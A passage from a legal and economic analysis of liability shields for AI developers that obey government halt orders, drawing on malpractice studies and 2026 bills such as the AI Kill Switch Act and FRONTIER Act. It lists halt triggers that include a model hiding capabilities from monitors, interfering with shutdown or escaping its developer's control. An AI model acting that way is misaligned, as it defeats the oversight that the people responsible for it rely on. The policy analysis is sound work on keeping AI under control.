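A legislature could help informed customers by letting developers waive the liability protection. A bank that could not tolerate an outage might then pay extra for a promise of damages if a halt order interrupted its service. A developer that thought a halt unlikely could charge little for that promise, and customers would have reason to be suspicious of a developer that refused to sell it at any reasonable price.

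### Governments that pay nothing

The usual objection to paying no compensation is that officials will treat halts as free, which economists call fiscal illusion. Suppose a model would cause $50 million of harm if it kept running, while halting it would cost the developer $100 million and customers $60 million. Halting it would be a mistake, but an agency that counts only the costs to its own budget sees a benefit of $50 million and no cost. If the agency had to pay the $160 million, it would let the model run. Blume and colleagues acknowledged that extra compensation may be necessary when officials think this way. A compliance shield doesn't correct fiscal illusion, because the government still pays nothing.

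Kaplow finds the objection incomplete, because agencies do not usually collect the benefits of their decisions either. An agency that prevents a $500 million cyberattack does not receive $500 million. If it had to pay for every halt out of its own budget, it might order too few. A developer facing a huge loss will also probably lobby harder against a halt than millions of people who each become slightly safer will lobby for it. Compensation would spread the cost over all taxpayers, which could weaken the opposition and might even lead to more halts.

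There is little evidence on which effect is larger. Kaplow cites a 1979 study by Cordes and Weisbrod, which found that federal highway money tended to shift toward states that required less compensation. That suggests that having to pay restrains officials. *Economic Implications of Takings*, a 1993 article in the *Vermont Law Review*, reaches the opposite conclusion from American farm policy, where compensation is normal and regulation has tended to expand. Claimants also misrepresent what they had expected to earn.

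Miceli and Segerson tried to solve both problems in *Regulatory Takings* (1994) by making compensation depend on conduct. Under one of the two rules they describe in *Takings* (1998), the government pays in full if its regulation was inefficient and nothing if it was efficient. In the example, the government would owe $160 million for a halt that prevented $50 million of harm, but nothing for one that prevented $200 million. The agency would then avoid unjustified halts. The developer would expect only justified halts, and therefore no compensation, so it would have no reason to over-invest.

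Under the other rule, the government pays only if the owner's investment was efficient at the time. A developer that started the project with a 50% chance of a halt would get nothing. If the chance had been 30%, the project would have gained society an average of $22 million, and the developer would qualify for payment. Developers would therefore avoid inefficient projects, and the agency, expecting to pay for halting efficient ones, would halt them only when the danger justified the cost. Miceli and Segerson think this rule is probably fairer, while the first is cheaper to run because the government would seldom have to pay.

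Both rules would be hard for courts to apply, because once the government has halted a model, nobody can observe how much harm it would have done, and some of the evidence may be classified. Another difficulty, raised by Kaplow, is that if there were a reliable way to identify bad policies, changing them would seem better than paying for them. This argument is less persuasive for an emergency halt, because customers may have been without the model for weeks by the time a court can review the order.

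### When stopping costs a developer too much

The threat of a ban without compensation can make people rush to act before the ban takes effect. Miceli and Segerson cite a study by Lueck and Michael (2003), which found that landowners near colonies of the endangered red-cockaded woodpecker were more likely to cut their timber early. If the owners waited, the birds might move in and the trees would become protected habitat. Owners who expect no compensation also have little reason to help regulators find out what lives on their land.

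A developer could do the same by publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, since nobody can recall them once people have downloaded copies. Suppose that publishing now would earn the developer $60 million. If it tests the model first, it has a 50% chance of earning $100 million and a 50% chance that the results lead to a halt and it earns nothing. Testing first is worth $50 million on average, so the developer publishes now, even if a dangerous model could do far more damage than that. Compensation of more than $20 million after a halt would persuade it to test first. A compliance shield wouldn't change its decision, because the model has no customers yet who could sue.

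A liability shield could matter more once a developer has received a halt order. Suppose obeying the order costs the developer $30 million a day in damages to customers, while defying it costs at most $20 million a day in fines. A developer that considers only money would keep the model running and save at least $10 million a day. The table shows how different rules would change its decision, with amounts in millions of dollars a day.

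| Rule | Cost of obeying | Cost of defying | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damages, fine of 20 | 30 | 20 | Defies |
| Shield, fine of 20 | 0 | 20 | Obeys |
| Damages, fine of 40 | 30 | 40 | Obeys |
| Damages, fine of 20, prison for executives | 30 | 20 and the risk of prison | Probably obeys |
| Shield, fine of 20, and 25 in lost profit from sales | 25 | 20 | Defies |

A higher fine secures obedience without taking away the customers' claims, so the developer keeps its full incentive to prevent a halt. But the fine must be larger if disobedience might go undetected. If the government has a 50% chance of detecting a secret training run, a $40 million fine costs the developer $20 million on average, and the fine would have to exceed $60 million to outweigh the $30 million in damages. A very high fine may also lead developers to over-comply, and it does little to deter a company that is already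 close to bankruptcy.

Criminal penalties work differently because a chief executive must serve a prison sentence personally. Anthropic was threatened with criminal penalties in June 2026 and obeyed the order the same evening.

As the last row of the table shows, a shield alone may not be enough to make a developer obey a halt order. A shield removes the damages but not the lost sales, which may be the larger cost for a developer with a popular model. A developer making $25 million a day from the model would still do better to ignore the order and pay the $20 million fine, even though no customer could sue it for stopping.

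Few developers are also likely to owe $30 million a day. Over 90 days that comes to $2.7 billion, more than 13 times what customers had prepaid in the running example, and existing contract law would excuse most claims for damages. Refunding the $200 million would cost that developer about $2.2 million a day, so a fine of $20 million would outweigh it. The calculation is more realistic for a developer that has promised its customers large payments during any outage, including one that the government orders.

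### Safe harbors and outside oversight

Much of the debate about liability protection for AI companies concerns safe harbors, which protect a company from suits if it follows specified practices. Weil and Arnold call them "a risky strategy" in their comments, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (Institute for Law & AI, 2025). Nobody yet knows how large the risks from AI are or which precautions work well, so a legislature cannot list everything a careful developer should do. Liability leaves that decision to the developer, which often knows most about its own systems, and makes it pay more when the harm is greater. A safe harbor based on transparency reports and outside checks would greatly weaken the developer's reasons to do anything more.

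This is an argument against harm immunity, and a compliance shield would still allow suits over such harm, but part of the argument applies to the shield too. Customers' claims give a developer an extra reason to prevent the incident that leads to a halt, as with the $35 million precaution that only the unshielded developer bought. Weil and Arnold also argue that insurance is unlikely to work without liability, because a company that cannot be sued has no reason to insure against other people's losses. A shielded developer would likewise stop buying insurance for its customers' losses in a halt. The hospital could buy its own, but its insurer would find it much harder to inspect the developer's safety tests.

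One view of contracts would give developers, users and intermediaries wide latitude to divide liability among themselves, except for harm to third parties, who never had a chance to bargain. This view applies almost unchanged to a liability shield for obeying a halt order. On that reasoning, a shield against a large bank's claims does little damage because the bank can negotiate a lower price, but a shield against claims by a hospital's patients is much harder to defend.

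Others want to offer liability protection in exchange for outside oversight. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that the government authorize private bodies to certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care. Developers could opt in, and those that did would be protected from tort suits over misuse by their users. Several bodies would compete, with safeguards against competing through leniency. Ball thinks a traditional regulator would adapt too slowly.

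Ball also proposes harm immunity. If a criminal used a certified developer's model to rob a bank's customers, the customers might be unable to sue the developer. Weil and Arnold's objection applies directly, because a certified developer would have less reason to exceed the standard. Ball could reply that the standard would be higher than what the law now requires, and that private bodies could revise it faster than a legislature.

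The exchange may be easier to justify for a compliance shield, because the people harmed by a dangerous model would keep their right to sue. A legislature could protect a developer from its customers' claims on the condition that an outside body had certified its precautions before the halt. This would be close to Miceli and Segerson's second rule, except that an auditor would judge the developer's conduct in advance, instead of a court judging it years later. If certification required the $35 million precaution, the developer in the example would buy it, since it would expect to make $15 million with the certificate and lose $10 million without it. The rule's success would depend heavily on the auditors, who might be reluctant to fail a developer that pays them.

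Under a conditional shield, developers that fail certification would still owe their customers damages for obeying a halt order. They would therefore have the most to gain by defying it, and they are also the developers whose models the government is most likely to need to stop. Fines and criminal penalties would have to be high enough to make them obey without a shield.

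## What natural experiments with immunity show

Economic models predict that firms take less care when nobody can sue them, but not how much less. No AI developer has yet obeyed a halt order under a compliance shield, so researchers have not been able to observe a shield's effect. The nearest evidence comes from American medicine, where the law has made some doctors and hospitals harder or impossible to sue, for reasons largely unrelated to how well they treated patients. Economists call such cases natural experiments because a law or an accident, rather than a researcher, determines who gets the protection.

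### Military hospitals

Active-duty members of the US armed forces cannot sue over negligent treatment by military doctors on a base. The Supreme Court established this bar in *Feres v. United States* (1950), and it still affects about 1.33 million people on active duty, according to Pacific Legal Foundation's *The Feres Doctrine* (2026). Their families and military retirees can sue over care in the same hospitals, and active-duty patients can sue over care in civilian hospitals.

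Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, used these differences to study about 2.45 million hospital stays between 2003 and 2013. Because military and civilian hospitals differ in many ways besides immunity, they measured the gap in care between the two for active-duty patients, then subtracted the gap for patients who could sue in both. For example, if military hospitals gave active-duty patients 8% less care than civilian hospitals did, and gave the other patients 3% less, the estimated effect of immunity would be the remaining 5%.

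Patients who go off base might still be sicker in ways the records do not show. As a second test, Frakes and Gruber studied the closure of 15 base hospitals, which forced many patients to go elsewhere. They found that after a closure, treatment intensity rose 3% to 4% more for active-duty patients, some of whom had just gained the right to sue, than for other patients.

*Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that both approaches yielded an estimate of about 5% less care for patients who could not sue. The gap was widest in diagnosis, where these patients had 22% fewer tests. Frakes and Gruber call their evidence suggestive. They found no sign that these patients did worse, but did not consider the question settled. Only 0.47% of patients died within 90 days, so a 5% increase in deaths would mean about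 one more death per 4,000 stays, which even a study this large could miss.

Frakes and Gruber also warned that military doctors are more likely than other doctors to be salaried, which may change how they respond to legal risk, and that service members are healthier than the general public. A limit that matters more for AI is that military hospitals also treated families and retirees, who could sue. Cutting back on infection control would have put those patients at risk too, so hospitals still had a legal reason not to do it. Frakes and Gruber therefore measured how doctors treat individual patients who cannot sue, and their results don't show how a hospital would behave if none of its patients could sue.

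### Caps on damages

Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The deterrent effect of tort law*, studied a change that applied to all of a hospital's patients. Between 2003 and 2005, Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas capped damages for pain and suffering in malpractice cases. Four set the cap between $250,000 and $500,000, and Florida set it higher. Patients could still sue, and the caps did not limit compensation for medical bills and lost wages.

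Zabinski and Black compared these states with 26 others that did not adopt caps in that period. They used 22 federal indicators of preventable harm in hospitals, such as infections and objects left inside patients after surgery. According to Needleman (2022), in *The California Malpractice Cap on Noneconomic Losses*, they estimated in a 2020 draft that these events rose by 16% after the caps, while malpractice payouts per physician fell by 31%. About 1.5% of the stays in the military data involved a safety incident, so a 16% increase from that level would be about one more incident for every 400 stays.

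Deaths did not rise noticeably. Nora Freeman Engstrom, a law professor who reviewed an early draft for the online law journal Jotwell, reported that safety declined gradually, so studies of the first year or two after a reform could miss the change. The pattern was similar across the indicators and the five states, which makes a coincidence less likely. But Zabinski and Black conceded that some other change in health care might be responsible, and that hospital billing records miss many injuries.

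Other researchers have mostly found less harm. Frakes and Jena (2014), in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, concluded that caps do not seem to affect the quality of care they could observe. Mello and colleagues reviewed 37 studies in 2020 and reported that most found no significant link between greater liability risk and better care. Needleman, who wants California to raise its cap, objects that a result can miss statistical significance simply because the sample is small. Needleman says the estimates in all but one of the studies were consistent with worse care when liability fell.

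Courtemanche and Garuccio (2026) cover more than 100 findings in the broadest recent review, *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* They conclude that caps on pain-and-suffering damages reduce malpractice risk and the overall amount of care, and generally do not harm patients. The Kentucky Hospital Association, whose members have an interest in such caps, paid for the review. Exceptions in the review include Zabinski and Black's result and a 2012 study by Cotet, who found more deaths from medical and surgical complications after caps took effect.

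Courtemanche and Garuccio acknowledge that some of the null results may only reflect imprecise estimates. They add that few of the older studies address the bias that arises when states adopt a reform at different times and its effects vary, a problem economists have only recently understood. The 16% figure is therefore better treated as a serious estimate from one good study than as an established fact.

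### Births

The effect of a reform can also depend on what fear of lawsuits was preventing. Currie and MacLeod (2006), in *First Do No Harm?*, studied millions of American births from 1989 to 2001, a period in which 25 states changed their injury laws. They examined how births in each county changed when its state's law did. Most of the new laws covered injury suits of every kind, so legislators were probably not reacting to trends in childbirth. Illinois and Ohio passed reforms that turned out to violate their constitutions and ended two years later, so the law in those states changed in both directions.

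Caps on pain-and-suffering damages led to more cesarean sections, more induced or stimulated labor and more complications. Reform of joint and several liability reduced all three. Under the traditional rule, a patient injured by several people could collect all the damages from any one of them, usually the richest, even if that defendant had caused only a small part of the harm. The reform allowed this only against defendants who were at least 50% responsible.

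Currie and MacLeod explain the difference with a model. In simplified form, a doctor chooses a probability of error, α, to maximize B(α) − αH, where H is the liability the doctor expects after an error and B(α) is the doctor's benefit from the work. B(α) rises with α because care takes time and effort. The doctor reduces care until the marginal benefit of raising α equals H.

Suppose B(α) is $4,000 × √α. If H is $20,000, the doctor chooses an error rate of 1%. If a cap lowers H to $16,000, the error rate rises to about 1.6%. Joint-liability reform instead gives doctors a reason to be more careful, because they become less likely to pay for other people's mistakes and their liability depends more on their own.

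Doctors earned roughly twice as much for a cesarean as for a normal delivery, and the operation took less of their time. The risk of a lawsuit had apparently been deterring some of them from operating in borderline cases. Complications that doctors could not have prevented did not change with the law, which supports this explanation. There was little evidence of any effect on the babies' health.

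In a later study of births, however, Frakes and Gruber found that immunity increased cesareans in military hospitals too, where higher fees are less likely to be the reason. Across all the reforms and studies that Courtemanche and Garuccio reviewed, ten findings point to fewer intensive procedures in childbirth, ten point to more, and 30 show no clear effect. The findings on joint-liability reform are more consistent, with six showing better obstetric care, three showing no effect, and none showing worse care.

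### Why the results differ

The amount of protection alone cannot explain the pattern, since Frakes and Gruber detected no harm from complete immunity while Zabinski and Black found harm from a partial cap. One likely reason is that the caps covered all patients. A Texas hospital saved money on claims by any patient, so it had less reason to pay for precautions that protect everyone, such as extra nurses.

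Researchers who count only deaths are less likely to detect a decline in care than those who count infections, because deaths are rare and have many causes. The choice of outcome is only part of the explanation, since Frakes and Gruber also had data on safety incidents.

Doctors also had reasons other than damages to be careful. Any payment to settle a malpractice claim is recorded in a federal data bank that hospitals can search, even under a cap. The financial pressure on individual doctors was weak even before the caps. Engstrom notes that only about 2% of negligently injured patients sue and a doctor's insurance premium seldom depends on the doctor's own record. A 16% increase is therefore surprising, unless hospitals responded more than doctors did.

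The conduct the law requires of a defendant may matter as much as the damages. Frakes and Jena found that after states raised the standard of care required by malpractice law, injuries to mothers and preventable complications fell in areas where care had been poor, with no detectable change elsewhere. They therefore warn against judging liability in general from the experience with caps on damages.

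### How far the evidence applies to AI developers

The medical studies are mainly about harm immunity. They apply to a compliance shield only to the extent that customers' claims over lost access give a developer a reason to prevent the incident that leads to a halt.

The state caps are a better comparison on that question than the military hospitals. A shield would apply to all of a developer's customers at once, and containing a model during tests protects all of them, much as infection control protects every patient. The lack of measurable harm in military hospitals is therefore less reassuring than it appears.

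Still, a shield would probably reduce a large developer's care by less than Zabinski and Black's estimate might suggest. Malpractice payouts fell by nearly a third under the caps, whereas customers' claims would be only a small part of what a large developer loses in a halt. The developer also has to worry about its reputation and regulators who can halt it again. On the other hand, doctors rarely pay claims themselves, while a developer without insurance would pay them in full.

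The results on testing suggest a different danger, over-compliance. A patient may sue a doctor who misses a disease but will seldom sue over an unnecessary scan. Patients who could sue had about 28% more tests than those who could not, or equivalently, those who could not sue had about 22% fewer. A shielded developer would have similarly one-sided incentives if it faced heavy fines for stopping too little and no claims for stopping too much.

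The cesarean results support the same conclusion. If only the fear of lawsuits stops firms from doing something profitable, such as dropping a bad contract during a halt, a shield will probably lead them to do it more often. The results of joint-liability reform are more encouraging because they suggest that protection can make people more careful if it ties their liability more closely to their own conduct.

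None of these studies examined people under an order to stop, so they did not test the main argument for a shield, that firms would obey sooner. They do offer some indirect support. Doctors changed how they treated patients because of lawsuits that would have cost most of them little money, and a developer's lawyers might likewise give customer claims too much weight in the first hours of a halt. The comparison is limited, though, because doctors make such decisions every day, usually without facing a penalty for the alternative, while a developer might receive one halt order in its history, under threat of fines or prison.

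Studies of conduct also leave out who bears the losses. Courtemanche and Garuccio point out that abolishing malpractice liability would look like a success on the usual measures, because doctors would order fewer unnecessary tests and more doctors would practice, but injured patients would have no right to compensation.

It would also be very hard to repeat these studies on AI developers. If five large developers each had a 10% chance of a halt in any year, one would expect five halts over ten years. A shield that made halts 16% more likely would raise that to 5.8, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Researchers would learn more by counting more frequent events, such as models escaping from tests, and by recording how many hours each halted firm took to comply and how many users it cut off unnecessarily.

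## What the AI bills of 2026 provide and how a protection clause could be written

Two bills introduced in the House of Representatives on July 23, 2026 would let the government halt AI models, but neither would protect developers from customer lawsuits if they obeyed. The AI Kill Switch Act grants no immunity, and the FRONTIER Act grants it only to the auditors who check developers' safety work. Several later proposals would make it easier to sue developers over harm. A legislature that wanted to protect developers for complying would have to write its own clause, and a few words in that clause could decide who bears losses of hundreds of millions of dollars.

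### The AI Kill Switch Act

Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) to stop AI systems from causing "catastrophic harm", according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The text introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives applies to firms that sell access to a model built with more than $100 million of computing power and earn at least $500 million a year from it. A cloud company that resells such a model could qualify as well as the developer. The Department of Homeland Security could issue an order only after one of these incidents had happened outside testing:

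- something interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the model down;
- the model does something its developer did not intend, and at least 10 people die or the damage reaches $100 million;
- the model hides a capability or action from the systems that monitor it;
- the developer or operator loses control of the model.

The firm would have to tell users about the order, as far as practicable, and explain how it might affect them. It would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and the request would fail if the department did not answer within five days. The firm could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The bill gives customers no similar right, so a company like Legion LegalTech would need another legal basis to challenge the order. The bill also does not provide for refunds or compensation.

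The bill could even make a halted developer easier to sue. The department would have to consider requiring developers to be able to move customers to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. If it adopted that requirement and a developer had no working backup, the hospital in the running example could cite the violation as evidence of negligence. Customers could also argue that late notice increased their losses.

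Because every order would follow an incident, customers could nearly always allege that the developer's carelessness had caused the incident. The department would have to consider a firm's good-faith efforts when setting a fine, but those efforts would not reduce what the firm owed its customers.

### The FRONTIER Act

Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) with five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that the bill's rules came from a much longer discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, and reached the House seven weeks after the draft appeared.

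Section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives' July bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, sale or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines this as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from certain kinds of incident. The Secretary could issue an order as a precaution, before any incident happened, which would make it harder for customers to blame the developer.

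The Secretary could start with a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. The developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days to hold it and decide. A final order could then last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it on new findings. The 90-day halt in the example could therefore be a 45-day provisional order followed by the first 45 days of a final order.

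No court could review the provisional order before the final order was issued, except on constitutional grounds. The developer could then ask the federal district court in Washington to set the final order aside. If the court did so on day 80, the developer would have cut off its customers for 80 days to comply with an order that the court found unlawful. If it had refused to comply, it would have risked a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and prison for willful violations. The bill does not address whether those customers could then sue.

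An order would also bind anyone who knows about it and "acts in concert or participation" with the developer in the forbidden work. This would probably cover a cloud provider that kept running a halted training job. But the provider could still demand its $300 million, because its chips would remain available for other work. Since the government would serve the order only on the developer, a provider that had only heard about it might also stop more work than the order required.

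Some of the bill's details would reduce disputes about over-compliance. An order would have to describe its restrictions and set a timeline for compliance. It could apply to particular users or purposes, so the Secretary could let hospitals keep access. Unless the order provided otherwise, it would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. A customer who had adapted the halted model would therefore have little basis for complaining that the developer had withdrawn the adapted version too.

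Before issuing a provisional order, the Secretary would normally have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. A developer that paused its model at that stage would be doing what the bill encourages, but it could be exposed to liability because it would have no order to show its customers.

The bill would also make section 8 the only way for the federal government to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Any other restriction on that ground would be unenforceable. This would protect developers from improvised orders, but it could hurt a developer that obeyed one before getting legal advice. If another agency sent a letter like the one Anthropic received in June, and based it on such a risk, customers could argue that the developer had been free to ignore it.

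### Immunity for auditors

The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire independent verification organizations, licensed by the Commerce Department, to assess their precautions at least every six months. Section 5 would make these organizations immune from suits over losses relating to "the materialization of a catastrophic risk" of a model they had assessed. The only exception is for willful misconduct that causes death or serious physical injury, a definition and a limit taken from the PREP Act.

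This is harm immunity, and it may not cover an auditor whose mistake causes a halt. An auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. Suppose the auditor misread a test, the Secretary halted a safe model, and the customers sued the auditor over their losses. No catastrophic risk would have materialized, so the immunity would arguably not apply. The auditor might still win on other grounds, because the law required the referral and the auditor had no contract with the customers. But a firm that expected such a suit might hesitate to refer a borderline result. A legislature could easily extend the immunity to referrals made in good faith.

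The section could also count against a halted developer in court, because a judge might conclude from the careful immunity for auditors that Congress deliberately left developers out. The bill would override some state rules on AI audits, transparency and incident reports but not general state laws, so customers could still sue under ordinary contract law.

### Later bills and Anthropic's draft

By December 2026, Rep. Lori Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act and other members of Congress had proposed two stronger bills, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Sen. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, from Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. All three bills would let the government block dangerous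 models, and none would override stronger state laws.

The SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary emergency halt powers almost immediately, while most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. The sponsors released an outline on November 19 and a discussion draft on December 2, according to Targeted News Service. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs promised civil penalties and "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models" in her office's press release, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The release doesn't mention protection for firms that obey a halt order, but it is short and could easily have omitted such a clause.

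Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. If a model broke into another company's computers, that company would have a stronger claim than it has now. The halted developer's customers might try to use a judgment in that case to prove that the developer had brought the order on itself. The judgment could help them only if it was based on fault, because a developer can be liable for something its model did without having been careless.

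Trahan has also proposed a CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI firms, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A statutory duty of care would give judges a standard for deciding whether a developer's own conduct had led to a halt.

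These proposals mainly concern harm, and a legislature could adopt them together with a compliance shield. The combination might be easier to pass than a shield alone, because it would also give rights to people injured by a model.

Anthropic has proposed a different kind of protection, a limit on when the government may halt a model. Its confidential draft bill would allow a halt only for a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The July FRONTIER Act uses the same figures but covers more dangers, including chemical and nuclear weapons. Under Anthropic's draft, only the Commerce Department could halt a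 model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*.

A limit like this is worth more to a developer than a liability shield, because the developer loses no sales if the halt never happens. Customers would also avoid losses. The public would be harmed if the limit blocked a halt that was needed. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today.

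### Bills that protect developers from suits over harm

Illinois Senate Bill 3444 and the federal RISE Act would give developers immunity from some claims over harm their products cause, not from claims over obeying a halt order. The Illinois bill covers disasters that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or cause at least $1 billion in property damage. The developer of a large model would not be liable for such a disaster if it had published the required safety and transparency reports and had not caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly. The RISE Act, which Sen. Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced in 2025, would protect developers from suits over errors their products make when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use them to serve clients. To qualify, a developer would have to publish technical documentation and explain the product's known limits. It would lose the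 protection if it engaged in reckless or willful misconduct.

Neither bill would help a developer much in a halt. In the earlier example, a doctor followed the software's advice on a dose and harmed a patient. The RISE Act might block the patient's suit against the developer, but a compliance shield would not. If the government then halted the model and the hospital lost $5 million, the RISE Act would not block the hospital's claim, because the loss would come from having no software rather than from a software error. The Illinois bill would not apply either, because the model would not have caused a disaster.

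### Saying nothing

The simplest option is to follow the July bills and leave private claims to existing law. A developer would then usually owe its customers refunds but not damages, and would still owe its cloud provider for reserved chips. Each firm would have to establish its own legal excuse for not performing, so the small vendor that supplied the hospital could be liable even though the developer was not.

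The developer's position would be weakest when it did more than an order required. If it paused at an official's request, or cut off users whom the order did not cover, it would usually need a contract term that allowed this. A developer that obeyed an invalid order in good faith would probably still be excused, though each state's courts would decide that for themselves. A negligent developer would lose the general excuse.

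### A defense modeled on section 707

Congress could instead copy the liability clause of the Defense Production Act and apply it to halt orders. The clause's broad wording would protect developers, cloud providers, resellers and the hospital's software vendor, even if the order later proved invalid. It would leave some other questions open, which three more paragraphs could settle:

> (1) A written request to suspend a model counts as an order for 14 days if it comes from an official with the power to issue one.
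>
> (2) A firm that in good faith stops more than the order requires is protected for seven days. After that, it is protected only if it could not reasonably have complied more narrowly.
>
> (3) This section suspends a contract only while the order lasts. It does not cancel a debt or a duty to refund fees for undelivered service. A firm may waive its protection by contract.

The paragraph on requests would protect a developer that paused a model after receiving notice under the FRONTIER Act. After two weeks, the official would have to issue an order or let the developer restore the model. The limit is there because a developer might welcome a long pause that freed its chips for more profitable work. The request would also have to be in writing and come from someone with the power to compel, so that courts would not have to decide what an official had implied in a phone call.

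The seven days allowed for over-compliance would have covered the first week of the June shutdown. For the remaining 11 days, Anthropic would have had to show that it could not reasonably have restored service to customers such as the Ohio accounting firm. It might well have succeeded, since the government took two weeks to clear a first group of organizations. A three-day limit would push firms to sort their customers sooner but could lead some to reconnect users whom the order covered. Under a longer limit, the developer would still owe refunds, so customers would mainly lose compensation for lost profits and switching expenses.

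The last paragraph would stop a developer from using a 90-day order to escape a three-year contract. It would also preserve the cloud provider's claim to its $300 million and any promise by the developer to pay customers during a halt.

Because a defense does not automatically end a lawsuit early, Congress could require the judge to consider it first, using the order and a certificate from the Secretary listing the models and users the order covered. The judge could dismiss most customers' claims without reviewing the developer's internal files. Disputes over excessive shutdowns would take longer, because the certificate would show what the government had ordered but not what else the developer could have done.

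The main objection is that this defense would ignore fault, as section 707 does. A developer whose carelessness let its model escape would owe its customers no more than one that had done everything right.

### PREP-style immunity

An immunity modeled on the PREP Act could be as short as this:

> If the Secretary has ordered or recommended the suspension of a model, a developer, cloud provider or reseller is immune from suit over any loss relating to the suspension, unless its willful misconduct caused the loss.

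A clause modeled on the PREP Act would work best for voluntary pauses. The Act takes effect when an official recommends a product, and this clause would protect a developer as soon as an official recommended stopping. If Congress also copied the Act's bar on court review, the developer would keep its immunity even if the order was invalid. A developer that withdrew three models when the order named one would probably be protected too, because it could describe the extra shutdowns as "relating to" the suspension.

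But, like the PREP Act's wording, "any loss" could cover refunds, money owed for cloud services and investors' claims, and the narrow exception for willful misconduct would apply to few abuses. A drafter could exclude refunds, debts and securities claims from the immunity and add a sentence to limit excessive shutdowns. With these changes, the clause would block much the same claims as the defense modeled on section 707. Its remaining advantage would be that judges could dismiss suits early, and the certificate would give the defense most of that advantage.

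### A defense with a fund and an exception for fault

The most elaborate option keeps the defense and its rules on requests, over-compliance and refunds, but withholds protection from a developer that brought the order on itself. A fund compensates customers in the meantime:

> (1) The defense does not protect a firm whose negligence was a substantial cause of the order, and that firm may not rely on a contract term that disclaims liability for suspensions. (2) The fund pays eligible customers without waiting for a decision on fault. It may then recover its payments from the negligent firm. (3) If a court sets the order aside, the Treasury repays the fund.

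The exception would apply only to the firm at fault. If a developer's negligence caused the order, the cloud companies that resold its model would keep their defense. The rule on contract terms is necessary because standard terms like Anthropic's already disclaim liability for suspensions that the law requires. If Congress left those terms in force, a negligent developer would seldom have to pay anything, even with the exception.

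Courts would still have to decide who was at fault, which could take years, but with the fund the hospital would not have to wait for the answer. The FRONTIER Act could also supply some of the evidence. Auditors would recommend corrective action to the largest developers, and each developer would have to reply in writing within 14 days. If a model escaped through a weakness that an auditor had told the developer to fix, a statute could presume that the developer was negligent. The statute could also presume that a developer was not negligent if it had made every recommended fix.

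A developer might hide an incident if reporting it could mean losing the defense. The July bill would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with penalties for those that don't. Congress could also bar customers from using the report itself as evidence of negligence, while letting them prove the same facts in other ways.

The exception could also give a careless developer a reason to defy the order, since stopping would expose it to claims. Based on the figures in the tables below, the developer would pay about $154 million in extra claims after a 90-day halt, on top of $200 million in refunds. The total is about $3.9 million for each day of the halt, well below the FRONTIER Act's maximum penalty of $10 million a day.

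Charging the Treasury for invalid orders would give officials some reason to be careful, though after *Hercules* Congress would have to appropriate the money explicitly. An agency might prolong a court case to postpone paying, so the fund should pay customers on the same schedule whether or not someone has challenged the order.

### The 90-day halt under each option

The tables apply the four options to the running example, with the addition of the 1,000 business customers from the industry levy example, whose switching costs total $150 million. The fund pays on the same terms as in that example. The government orders only the developer to stop, and the developer's contracts do not let it keep fees for undelivered service.

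The first table shows who bears each loss if the developer was careful.

| Loss | No clause | Defense | PREP-style immunity | Defense with fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepaid fees, $200 million | Developer | Developer | Probably customers | Developer |
| Switching costs, $150 million | Customers | Customers | Customers | Fund $80 million, customers $70 million |
| Cloud bill, $300 million | Developer | Developer | Uncertain: developer or cloud provider | Developer |
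| Hospital's loss, $5 million | Hospital or its software vendor | Hospital | Hospital | Fund $3.96 million, hospital $1.04 million |
| Fall in market value, $20 billion | Shareholders | Shareholders | Shareholders | Shareholders |

A defense would change little for a careful developer. The developer would pay $500 million with or without the clause, because existing law already excuses most of what the defense covers. It would mainly save on legal costs and be better protected in harder cases, such as an informal request or an order that a court later set aside. The vendor would gain more, because it could no longer lose a suit over an order it had never received.

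The immunity would shift far more money. If it covered refunds, the customers would lose $350 million instead of $150 million. If it also covered the cloud bill, the provider would lose $300 million.

The second table shows the developer's total payments in millions of dollars, depending on whether its negligence caused the order. The figures leave out legal fees, fines and the ordinary levy.

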